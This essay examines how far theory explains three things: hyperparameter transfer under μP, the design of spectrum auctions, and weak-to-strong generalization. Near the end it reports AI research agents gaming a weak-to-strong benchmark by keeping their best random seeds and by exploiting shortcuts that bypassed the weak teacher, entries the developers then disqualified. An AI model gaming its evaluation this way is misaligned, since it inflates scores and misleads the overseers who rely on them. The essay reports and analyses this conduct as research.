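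Yang and colleagues pointed out that their theory did not explain why transfer should be useful. Transfer works only if the small model is wide enough that its best learning rate has nearly reached its final value. But if the small model were close to the infinite-width limit in every respect, it would perform as well as the large one, and nobody would need to train the large one. The best learning rate must therefore converge much faster than the loss as width grows, which they called a theoretical puzzle.

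*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) is one of the later papers on the puzzle. According to Simon and colleagues, it and two related studies suggest that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

### Measuring alignment

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) examined the alignment assumption in tens of thousands of transformers with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They measured how well each layer's weights lined up with its inputs, on a scale where 0.5 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment. In models with 1.9 billion parameters trained with Adam, the measure started at 0.5 and varied a lot during training. It never exceeded 0.8 in the main hidden layers, although it briefly exceeded 0.9 in the output layer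 under μP. μP's assumption is about individual updates to the weights, so a measure of a layer's whole weights tests it only indirectly.

Yang and colleagues had argued that μP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across widths. Everett and colleagues found that all four parametrizations they tried allowed it if each type of layer had its own learning rate. The best combination for Adam used standard starting weights, with a constant learning rate for the embedding and a rate proportional to 1/width for the other layers. This combination keeps μP's learning rates but not its smaller starting weights in the output layer, so at least one part of the theory's recipe seems unnecessary.

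*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) replaces full alignment with an intermediate value. For a model 16 times as wide, it divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 8 instead of 16. The paper reports excellent transfer with this rule in a transformer that keeps its weights and activations normalized. It also reports alignment measurements consistent with the rule.

### When weight decay takes over

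Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) made a stronger objection in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They measured alignment while training language models based on Meta's LLaMA design, and concluded that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start.

In a hidden layer 16 times as wide, μP makes each update 16 times smaller but the starting weights only 4 times smaller, so each update is a quarter as large relative to the weights. Under μP's assumptions, this smaller update still changes the layer's output by the same proportion as in the narrower layer, because updates in the wider layer align with the inputs enough better than the starting weights do to make up the difference. Kosson and colleagues found that this advantage soon disappeared, and that for most of training, updates and weights were about equally aligned with the inputs at every width. The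 smaller relative update then changes the output by only a quarter as much, and the wide network's features change too slowly.

Weight decay can correct this. The optimizer shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step, and training updates make them grow again. The two effects eventually balance, and the relative size of an update is then proportional to

√(learning rate × weight decay).

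In the usual version of weight decay, dividing the learning rate by 16 doesn't change the weight-decay setting, so relative updates stay a quarter as large. In *independent* weight decay, developers multiply that setting by 16 to compensate. This keeps the product of the learning rate and the setting the same, so relative updates end up the same size in narrow and wide networks.

Several teams had already found that μP worked well only with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this in networks with up to a billion parameters and offered an explanation. Transfer is poor with the usual form of weight decay, which preserves μP's prescribed scaling throughout training, and good with the independent form, which eventually cancels that scaling.

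They traced the loss of alignment to the number of tokens in each training batch. When a network updates its weights on a batch, each token contributes a part perfectly aligned with its own input. The other tokens' parts are mostly unrelated to that input, and they add up. In a simplified calculation with uncorrelated tokens, the unrelated parts outweigh the aligned one by a factor of √(batch size/width). For a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 2,048, the factor is about 23. If the width goes to infinity with the batch size fixed, the factor goes to zero. Early in training, tokens tend to push the weights in similar directions, which keeps alignment high for a while. The neural tangent kernel had failed in ordinary networks for a similar reason, because its limit also made the width much larger than the amount of data.

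In this account, μP's smaller learning rate helps mainly by making early updates gentler, as a *warmup* does by raising the learning rate gradually at the start. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing μP's scaling with warmup. A linear warmup was not enough, even when it lasted for half of training. An exponential warmup reproduced most of the benefit, although it could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. This test is better evidence for their account than another graph of successful transfer would be, because it changed the proposed cause directly.

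### The embedding layer

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) agreed that existing theory was inadequate but explained μP's advantage differently. They identified four differences between μP and standard scaling and tested all 16 combinations.

Most of μP's advantage came from the embedding's learning rate. In their version of standard scaling, the learning rate of every layer, including the embedding, falls as 1/width. Keeping the embedding's rate constant made standard scaling about as good as μP, while lowering the embedding's rate in μP made training unstable. μP's smaller starting weights in the output layer made little difference, as Everett and colleagues' results suggest. Kalra and Barkeshli could not fully explain why a layer that learns too slowly destabilizes the rest of the network.

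They also questioned the importance of weight decay. It made the loss easier to predict across widths, but some of their stable models transferred well without it, and it could not fix the least stable ones. Kosson and colleagues had also seen partial transfer without weight decay, and suggested that weights in that case grow until their size is proportional to the learning rate, which also makes relative updates similar across widths.

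The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, and could both be right about different parts of the recipe, because the experiments varied different things. Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding's learning rate constant and tested whether the hidden layers' rate has to fall with width. Kalra and Barkeshli let the hidden layers' rate fall in every version and tested whether the embedding's should fall too. When they used weight decay, they scaled it in the independent way, so their main comparisons did not test the usual version. They trained each configuration only once, on one dataset, with models of up to about a billion parameters.

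### A proof for linear networks

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof of learning rate transfer across widths, for deep linear networks. As the width goes to infinity, the best learning rate after any fixed number of training steps approaches a constant above zero under μP but shrinks towards zero under standard scaling. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) still describes Hayou's proof as the first formal one.

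The proof fills a gap, since the earlier argument had not established that stable training steps imply a stable best learning rate. But it does little to resolve the dispute over language models, because it covers only networks without nonlinear steps and fixes the number of training steps while the width grows. Developers usually train larger models for longer, and the dispute is largely about what happens late in training.

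### A successful prediction with a disputed explanation

μP's prediction has passed the kind of test that the neural tangent kernel failed. Researchers checked it in large language models, and the best learning rate could easily have moved, as it did under standard scaling. This is strong evidence that μP is a useful way to set learning rates for models and training methods like those tested.

Better transfer under μP is much weaker evidence for the theory's explanation, because we would also expect it if the benefit came from gentler early updates or from a faster embedding. The measurements of alignment and the experiments that changed one ingredient at a time distinguish these explanations, and they count against the theory's explanation for most of training. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory in general, also write that μP's theory "does not fully account for its empirical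 effectiveness".

The explanation affects what developers expect in new conditions. A developer who trusted the original account would probably choose the usual form of weight decay, which preserves μP's scaling throughout training, and would get poor transfer on a long run. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), citing recent research, also reports that μP's benefits appear mainly early in training and that longer runs require changes to weight decay.

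Learning rates can also transfer better than the theory gives reason to expect. The theory assumes a fixed number of training steps, so it doesn't predict transfer when larger models train for longer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that μP kept the best learning rate roughly stable in that setting too, although it cites another study in which μP set the rate considerably too high. Ghosh and colleagues found that the best rate shifted more with width under Muon, a newer training method, than under Adam. In one set of Muon experiments, reusing the small model's learning rate made wide models measurably worse. In another, the best rate also shifted, but the loss was so insensitive to the learning rate that reusing the old one did almost no harm.

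## Spectrum auctions: from theory to laboratory trial to national sale

A government that sells rights to a band of radio frequencies usually gets one attempt, and bad rules can cost it billions. In 1993, the US Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had never run an auction, to start selling licences by the following summer. Economists designed the sale using theory that covered only simpler cases, then tested the rules and software on students. The auctions went well, and philosophers still disagree about whether their success was due to the theory or the experiments.

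### Licences that are worth more together

Two licences are *complements* if owning one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less valuable. Licences for neighbouring regions can be complements, because a phone company that owns both can offer seamless service and avoid interference at the boundary.

In *The Greatest Auction in History*, McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie show why complements cause trouble when a government sells licences one at a time. McMillan advised the FCC on its auctions, and McAfee advised a bidder. In their example, a bidder would pay $1 for either of two licences alone and $3 for the pair. If it expects the second licence to cost $1, it can sensibly pay up to $2 for the first. Once it owns the first, the second is worth $2 to it, so it would pay up to that much. It could end up paying $4 for a pair worth $3. Economists call this the *exposure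 problem*.

The difficulty remains when both licences are sold at once. Suppose a rival wants only one licence and would pay $1.75 for either. The licences are worth $3 in total if the first bidder gets both, and $2.75 if each bidder gets one. But the rival will want a licence unless each costs at least $1.75, and the pair would then cost at least $3.50, more than the first bidder would pay. If either licence costs less than $1.75, both bidders want the same one or a licence goes unsold. This market therefore lacks the kind of equilibrium price that Smith's classroom markets could approach.

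New Zealand had already relied on an auction theorem outside its conditions. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the licence is worth to it. Milgrom (2004) explains in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* that this works for several licences only if the value of each is independent of the others. In 1990, New Zealand held separate, simultaneous second-price auctions for nearly identical television licences, and bidders had to guess which ones their rivals would choose. One firm bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won only one, for NZ$100,000. Another firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. Consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million.

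### The simultaneous ascending auction

The FCC chose a design based on proposals by Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. Under this design, the FCC offers all the licences at once, in a series of rounds. In each round, bidders can bid on any of the licences, and the FCC then announces the highest bid on each. Bidding on every licence stays open until a round brings no new bids on any licence. A bidder who is outbid on one licence can therefore switch to a cheaper substitute.

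Theory gave a reason to let bidders see one another's bids. A bidder who is unsure what a licence is worth must worry about the *winner's curse*, in which the winner is whoever overestimated the value most. Seeing rivals' bids lets bidders learn something about the rivals' estimates and bid less cautiously. But open bidding also makes collusion easier, and theory did not determine which effect would be larger.

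The design also gave every bidder a reason to wait and see what others would pay, and if everyone waited, nobody would bid. Milgrom and Wilson's solution was the *activity rule*, which requires bidders to stay active on a minimum share of the licences they hope to win. With a 50 percent requirement, a bidder that wants 12 licences must hold the highest bid or make a new one on at least six. Bidders that do less can bid on fewer licences later. The first auctions raised the requirement from 33 to 67 and then 100 percent. Under a 33 percent requirement, prices could stop rising while bidders still wanted about three times as many licences as were on sale.

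Theory also helped with smaller choices, such as the minimum increase between rounds. Halving the increase roughly doubles the length of the auction. With a large increase, the wrong bidder can win a licence, but only if the two highest valuations are less than one increase apart. The chance of this mistake and the largest possible loss from it are both roughly proportional to the increase, so the expected loss is proportional to the square of the increase. Milgrom argued that even a 10 percent increase would reduce efficiency by only about 1 percent. The FCC remained wary of large increases and made the increase depend on how much bidding there was.

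Theory left other choices open. Allowing bids on whole packages of licences would have solved the exposure problem but created a different one. Suppose one company bids $10 million for a pair, and two smaller companies each value one of the licences at $6 million. Together they could outbid the larger company, but each would like the other to pay most of the total, so both may bid too little. Which problem was worse depended on how strongly the licences complemented one another, which nobody knew. The FCC rejected package bids, partly because they were complicated.

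### What the laboratory trials changed

Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, worked on the auctions from autumn 1993. Plott (1997) describes in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* how experiments contributed to the rules, software and running of the first sales. The philosophers Alexandrova and Northcott reconstruct the details in *Progress in Economics*.

One trial revealed a problem with an auction format in which the price rose continuously until only one bidder remained. Some bidders stayed in only to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they did not want. The resulting price bubbles were larger when bidders could tell that rivals were still in. Plott knew of no theory that explained this. Withholding the information reduced the bubbles, but he warned that bidders in the same room might still infer it from the click of a key or the blink of a screen.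 An auction's outcome could therefore depend on details that no model included.

The experiments also showed that the effect of one rule often depended on the other rules and on the software. Plott's team therefore tested complete sets of rules together with the software, in three stages. First, Caltech undergraduates used the FCC's software to bid for licences whose values the experimenters had assigned. The team then paid the same students to try to derail the auction, for instance by withdrawing and then bidding again, and to keep diaries of what they did. Finally, a separate program repeated the FCC program's calculations on the experimental data so the team could find errors and trace their causes. The FCC kept using such methods. Its *Auction Test Data* page describes trials in 2000 in which graduate students earned money for each program defect they found.

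The FCC tried to ease the exposure problem by letting bidders withdraw a bid if they paid any shortfall between that bid and the eventual sale price. Porter (1999) tested this rule in a later experiment, *The Effect of Bid Withdrawal in a Multi-Object Auction*, and found that it raised efficiency and revenue but also made individual losses larger. Bidders as a group ended up worse off because the increase in prices exceeded their gains from the better allocation.

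The first sale opened in July 1994 and ran smoothly. Plott sat on a committee that advised the FCC during the auction, and his experiments had shown that the FCC could change the time between rounds without much effect on efficiency. Seven auctions over two years raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. Similar licences sold for similar prices, many bidders assembled the regional groups of licences they wanted, and few changed hands soon afterwards. Alexandrova and Northcott cite one dissenter, Edward Nik-Khah, who argues that the auctions succeeded only in raising money and failed at other official goals, such as spreading ownership more widely.

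### Theory, experiment and the credit for success

The philosopher Francesco Guala (2001) gives a detailed history of the design in *Building economic machines*. He argues that the laboratory results carried over because the designers made the real auction resemble the laboratory one. They used the rules and software they had tested, and controlled what they could of the surroundings. On this reading, the experiments were evidence about the rules, software and surroundings in combination, and anyone who changed one of them would have to test the combination again.

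Guala also describes how researchers judged whether the real auction was efficient, although firms kept their valuations secret. They ran laboratory auctions with similar numbers of licences and assigned bidders values based on their best guesses about the firms' valuations. These auctions were efficient, which the researchers could check because they knew the bidders' values. Prices in the real auction followed similar paths, so the researchers inferred that it was efficient too. This is some evidence, but the guesses could have been wrong, and an inefficient auction might have produced similar prices.

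Alexandrova and Northcott go further and argue that the auction's success did not confirm the theory at all. The models typically assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets and a single item for sale, and nobody could work out what would happen without those assumptions. In their view, a model supplied only a template, such as "open auctions defeat the winner's curse under certain conditions", and the designers had to use experiments to find conditions that made it true. They compare this to motor racing, where every team knows Newtonian mechanics but those that can afford the most testing tend to build the fastest cars. They also note that much the same theory had been available when New Zealand's auctions failed.

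The game theorists give a different account. McAfee and McMillan (1996), in *Analyzing the Airwaves Auction*, present the design as a case study in applying economic theory and write that the FCC chose a new kind of auction because theorists predicted better results. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie later made a more modest claim, calling theory "a guide, not a destination". They accept that no theorem identified the best design, but say that theory identified the most important factors and made the trade-offs clear.

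The accounts differ even about the origin of the activity rule. Alexandrova and Northcott describe it as a feature experimenters added to counter the winner's curse, while both Milgrom and McAfee et al. say theorists invented it to stop bidders from waiting. Milgrom's account is first-hand, and the rule does solve the problem of waiting, so the theorists probably deserve credit for the idea. The broad decisions to use open bidding and not to allow package bids also came before the later experiments.

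The claim that the auctions gave the theory no support therefore seems too strong. Theorists had argued that if bidders could switch freely between substitutes, the prices of those substitutes would converge. Those prices did end up close, which had often not happened in older kinds of auction. This supports that argument, although it does not show that bidders were as rational as the models assumed. Alexandrova and Northcott make a stronger case about the decision to run the auction. Without the trials, the FCC would have had little reason to trust that this combination of rules and software would work.

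### Similar rules, very different results

In 2000, six European countries auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks, all with some form of ascending auction. Klemperer (2001) compares the results in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*. He was the British government's main adviser on auction theory, so he was not a neutral judge.

| Country, in order of sale | Bidders | Licences | Revenue per head (euros) |
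|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 13 | 5 | 650 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 5 | 170 |
| Germany | 7 | 4 to 6 | 615 |
| Italy | 6 | 5 | 240 |
| Austria | 6 | 4 to 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Klemperer explains most of the variation by how many firms entered and how easily they could collude. Basic auction models take the number of bidders as given and assume they compete. A firm deciding whether to enter a real auction with open bidding knows that a stronger rival can always outbid it. Britain had four established mobile operators and five licences, so at least one newcomer was certain to win, and nine newcomers took part. The Netherlands copied the design but had five established operators for its five licences. Most potential newcomers formed partnerships with those operators instead of bidding against them, and the only one that still competed quit after a rival threatened to sue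 it.

Switzerland allowed firms to make joint-bidding agreements at the last minute, and the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the auction. With four licences on sale, the firms paid little more than the minimum price, which the government had set very low.

Germany and Austria each auctioned twelve blocks of spectrum, and a licence consisted of two or three blocks. In Germany, the two largest operators could have settled for two blocks each and ended the auction early, but the price kept rising until it neared the British level. Three months later, six firms entered the Austrian auction. The largest operator had said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others behaved similarly, and bidding stopped soon after it began.

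Falling enthusiasm for 3G explains some of the decline, since European telecom shares lost more than a third of their value between the British and Swiss auctions. But analysts still expected Switzerland to raise 400 to 600 euros per head a week before its sale. Klemperer had also predicted the Dutch problem in advance, which makes his explanation more convincing than one devised afterwards. Denmark then acted on his argument in 2001, when it had four operators and four licences. It used sealed bids to give weaker firms a chance, attracted a newcomer and raised 95 euros per head, nearly double what most analysts had expected. (Klemperer cautions that nobody can tell from revenue whether the licences went to the firms that valued them most, which was most governments' main aim.)

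Laboratory trials of the bidding rules would probably not have revealed the entry problem, because experimenters recruit the bidders themselves. Thinking about the market led Britain's advisers to fear that newcomers would stay away when only four licences were available, so they proposed a hybrid design that ended with sealed bids. It performed extremely well when they tested it in the laboratory. They switched to a simple ascending auction when a fifth licence became available.

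### When laboratory results carry over

In 1982, Vernon Smith proposed a principle he called *parallelism*, which says that what experimental economists learn about people and institutions in the laboratory also applies outside it under similar conditions. It is hard to know which conditions matter. Guala (1999), in *Economics and the Laboratory*, argues that only evidence can settle whether parallelism holds. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that every laboratory test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the payments are large enough and the participants are relevant.

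In an influential 2007 article, Steven Levitt and John List questioned how often such assumptions hold. They focused mainly on experiments about generosity and fairness. Participants in these experiments know that researchers are watching them, usually play for small sums in an artificial setting, and have chosen to take part. In one of List's studies, sports-card dealers in a laboratory-style experiment gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, but they did this much less in their ordinary trade when buyers could not easily check quality.

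Colin Camerer replied that most experiments aim to test general principles and need not imitate any particular setting. He also reviewed studies designed to match a laboratory task to a field setting, and found no replicated evidence that the main results failed to carry over. This finding is narrow because few such studies existed and the matching had removed many of the differences that worried Levitt and List.

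Newer comparisons of laboratory and field results are mixed. In 2015, Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas combined 11 laboratory and 23 field estimates of how much workers' productivity rises when their co-workers become more productive, and the two averages were close. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in standard generosity games with the same people's behaviour outside the laboratory. The games predicted that behaviour poorly. A general success rate for laboratory experiments would therefore be little evidence about any particular one.

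Auction experiments have sometimes predicted bidders' tactics well. In early FCC auctions, some firms raised bids by far more than necessary, bid on licences they did not want to keep their eligibility, or retaliated against rivals. According to Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, David Porter and Vernon Smith observed that these tactics surprised the FCC and some economists, although experimenters had often seen them in the laboratory.

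Unlike most researchers, the FCC could also change the target system to match the experiment, by requiring real bidders to use the tested software and obey the tested rules. It could not require firms to enter or compete, but enough of them did both. The Dutch and Swiss governments copied Britain's rules without the conditions that had attracted bidders there. Levitt and List had listed participants' self-selection as a reason to doubt laboratory results, and in these auctions it mattered more than most details of the bidding.

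## Weak-to-strong training: from a geometric theorem to a production model

The FCC could rehearse its auction with the rules and software it planned to use. A realistic rehearsal is harder for alignment researchers, who want to know how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces those they rate highly. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, the raters may not be able to tell whether it is safe to run. When people can't judge a system's answers, they also can't score a test of how well they supervise it.

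Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a stand-in for this problem, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. Researchers train the weak model on correct answers, use it to label new examples, and train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the strong model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is then

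PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

A student could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a capable model may already be able to do a task and only need to learn which task its trainers want. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level teacher. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's, raised the median recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest teacher and largest student. But on the task closest to real alignment training, predicting which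 of two chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent.

Burns and colleagues also listed ways their experiment differs from the case it is meant to represent, in which people supervise more capable systems. Future models will probably contain a lot of knowledge about human behaviour, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's student models imitate a small model's mistakes. The training data of today's students also included many human-level answers, which may make their abilities unusually easy to draw out. There are therefore two gaps between a theory of weak-to-strong training and its intended use, one between its assumptions and real language models, and another between those models and people supervising more capable systems.

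### A gain that follows from geometry

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that under certain conditions the student must do at least as well as its teacher. Their student keeps most of its network fixed and learns only the last step, such as a linear layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. The functions it could learn this way form its *class*.

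The theorem measures error by the average squared difference from the correct answers. It assumes that the class is *convex*, which means that mixing any two of its functions in any proportion gives another function in the class. It also assumes that the class contains the target, the function that gives the correct answers, and that the student finds the function in its class closest to the teacher's labels. Then

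student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's.

The proof treats each function as a point, with one coordinate for its answer to each input. Suppose there are three inputs with correct answers 3, 4 and 0, so that the target is (3, 4, 0). Let the class be the plane *z* = 0, which contains every function that answers 0 to the third input. If the teacher is (3, 2, 1), the closest point in the plane is (3, 2, 0), and that is the student. The squared distance from the target is 4 + 1 = 5 for the teacher and 4 for the student, and the squared distance between student and teacher is 1. So 5 = 4 + 1, and the student improves on the teacher by exactly the misfit. (Dividing each number by three would give averages, with the same result.)

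For the general case, call the target *T*, the teacher *W* and the student *S*. Since the class is convex and contains both *S* and *T*, it contains the whole line between them. After a step along that line from *S*, covering a fraction *t* of the way to *T*, the squared distance to the teacher is

|*W* − *S*|² − 2*t*(*W* − *S*)·(*T* − *S*) + *t*²|*T* − *S*|².

This can't be smaller than |*W* − *S*|², because *S* is already the closest point to *W*. When *t* is tiny the last term is negligible, so the product (*W* − *S*)·(*T* − *S*) can't be positive. In other words, the angle at *S* is a right angle or wider. The teacher's error is

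|*W* − *T*|² = |*W* − *S*|² + |*S* − *T*|² − 2(*W* − *S*)·(*T* − *S*),

and the final term can only add to the total. The teacher's error is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error. When the angle is exactly 90 degrees, this is Pythagoras's theorem.

The gain can exceed the misfit if the class has an edge. Suppose the class includes only the part of the plane where *y* is at least 3. The student is then (3, 3, 0), with an error of 1 and a misfit of 2, so its gain over the teacher is 4.

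In the original example, the teacher made two mistakes. The student avoided the one on the third input because no function in its class can make it, but copied the larger one on the second input. If the class were flexible enough to contain the teacher, the student would copy the teacher exactly, and both the misfit and the gain would be zero.

Large language models are very flexible, and Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data their students would imitate the teacher perfectly. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks. Some of the students' improvement therefore seems to have come from stopping before they fit the teacher perfectly, whereas the theorem assumes a perfect fit within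 a limited class. The theorem may better match another of their experiments. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that they also found gains when the student's internal features stayed fixed.

### A test that could hardly fail

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic data. A random network turned 8 input numbers into 16 features, and each of 100 tasks was a random linear function of those features. The teachers' features came from a two-layer network and the students' from an eight-layer one, both trained beforehand on other tasks. In one version, the students instead had the exact features used to define the tasks. Teachers and students learned only a linear layer on these features. The paper reports that the gain was "more or less exactly the misfit".

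With the target's exact features, almost no other result was possible. The linear functions of a fixed set of features form a class without edges, like the full plane in the example, so the student can step from *S* either towards *T* or directly away from it. Neither step can bring it closer to the teacher, so the angle must be exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality, whatever the teacher has learned. The experiment was verification in the engineers' sense, because only a bug, incomplete training or sampling error could have spoiled the match. Sampling error was likely to be small, since each student had 2,000 labels to learn about 16 weights.

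The target lay slightly outside the class in the other versions, but algebra still governs the result. If *P* is the point in a linear class closest to the target, then

gain = misfit − 2(*W* − *S*)·(*T* − *P*).

The correction is small if the class nearly contains the target, or if the parts of the teacher and the target that lie outside the class are unrelated. It is large if the teacher is nearly perfect. When *W* equals *T*, the correction is twice the misfit, and the student is worse than its teacher by exactly the misfit.

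Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal when they swapped the two networks so that the one with better features did the teaching, and the new plots were mirror images of the old ones. They saw a similar pattern without swapping when they trained the features on 5 tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 tasks with 2,000. With so little data, the smaller network had learned better features than the larger one, so size did not determine which was the "strong" network.

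The same amount of disagreement can therefore mean that the student has improved on its teacher or become worse. Researchers who have the correct answers can check which. People supervising a more capable system could measure how much it disagrees with them, but they could not tell from that alone whether the disagreement was good or bad.

### What happened on real data

Charikar and colleagues also tested the theory on molecules, using a 12-layer transformer trained on chemical data as the student and eight much smaller ones as teachers. They report that the misfit accurately characterized the gain, and that plots for essay scores and French reviews largely followed the same trend.

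The molecular results also test the inequality. If the theorem's assumptions held exactly, the teacher's error minus the misfit would be an upper limit on the student's error. This suggests choosing the student with the lowest limit, which requires no correct labels beyond those used to measure the teacher's error. The table shows how that rule worked for each property.

| Property | Limit for the chosen student | Its actual error | Lowest error among the eight students |
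|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity for fats | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Solubility in water | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Energy released or absorbed on dissolving | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule picked the best student for two of the three properties, so the misfit was useful for ranking. But the average error exceeded the supposed limit for all 24 combinations of teacher and property, and five of the limits were negative, although a squared error can't be. Charikar and colleagues acknowledged the negative values as a sign that the error terms were not negligible in a more general version of their theorem, which allows for finite data and a target outside the class.

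Squared error suits numerical answers, but most of Burns and colleagues' tasks involved choosing between options. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks. The extension requires the student to minimize its divergence from the teacher in the opposite direction from standard training. The student must also combine many classifiers (100 in the experiments), because single classifiers do not form a convex class.

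On synthetic data, the gain again nearly equalled the misfit. On four language datasets, every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students disagreed more with the teacher and performed better. But on these and on two image datasets, the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, although under the theorem it should be at least as large, up to an error term.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the discrepancy to the assumption that the class contains the target, because even students trained on correct labels made substantial errors. When they measured error against the best such student's predictions instead of the correct answers, gain and misfit agreed better, which supports their explanation. But the match improved because they had replaced the real target with one that satisfied the assumption, and people who supervise an AI system want correct answers.

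*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumptions about convexity and the target. Its inequality instead has an extra term that vanishes if the student's predictions match an average over all the teachers that could have produced it. Researchers generally can't compute this average, so the theorem covers more models but seldom guarantees in advance that a particular student will improve. In one regression example, Xu and colleagues proved that the term vanishes as the student grows. They also used the theory to design a new loss that combines cross-entropy with its reverse, and it consistently improved students in their experiments. This is better evidence that the theory is useful than another match on synthetic data, because the new loss could have made no difference.

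These theories still simplify how language models learn. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lets the student's features change during training, as they do when developers fine-tune a whole model, but its student is a two-layer network. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines a rival explanation, that students gain because they and their teachers know different things. If so, a student with 60 percent accuracy could reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher with 70 percent. Under both explanations, gains should be larger when the two models differ more, so a correlation between disagreement and gain does little to show which is right.

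### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better weak-to-strong methods. The copies had a place to run experiments, a shared forum and access to a server that returned a PGR for each submission. The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

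Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set had in effect become part of the search, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best result, which can raise a score without improving the method.

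The misfit theorem did not predict these methods. In the theorem, the student fits the teacher's labels as they are, whereas the agents mostly looked for ways to correct, filter or reweight them. One method prompts the untrained student to choose between two replies, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, combines this estimate with the student's choices to correct the labels, and trains the student on the result. After two rounds, the PGR was 0.78. The success of such methods and their failure elsewhere provide little evidence about the theorem, but they do show how far a result on small models can carry over.

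Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods from the chat task to checking mathematical answers and computer code. They adjusted numerical settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the results.

| Task | Best method's PGR | Second method's PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Worse than the teacher |

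The best method's result on coding was about half its result on mathematics, though still double the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate on code. Mathematics and coding were independent tests of whether the methods work on other tasks, and the best method passed both. However, both tests used the same small models, so they could not show whether the methods would work on larger ones.

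The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 was apparently never tried on a production model.

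The technical report's explanation is that the method needs the untrained model to have fairly clear preferences, and that on the production data these were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for the preferences too crudely, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first. The trial is thus weak evidence that such methods can't work at scale. It also changed the model, the data and the training system all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. The high score on small models had not indicated the problem.

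The agents also found shortcuts that bypassed the teacher. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder questions to catch methods that worked only on the training data, but some shortcuts worked on the harder questions too. Unfamiliar questions aren't an independent test if they contain the pattern a method exploits. Wen and colleagues recommended searching for methods across several tasks and then testing the results on entirely new datasets.

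### A broader test across ten alignment failures

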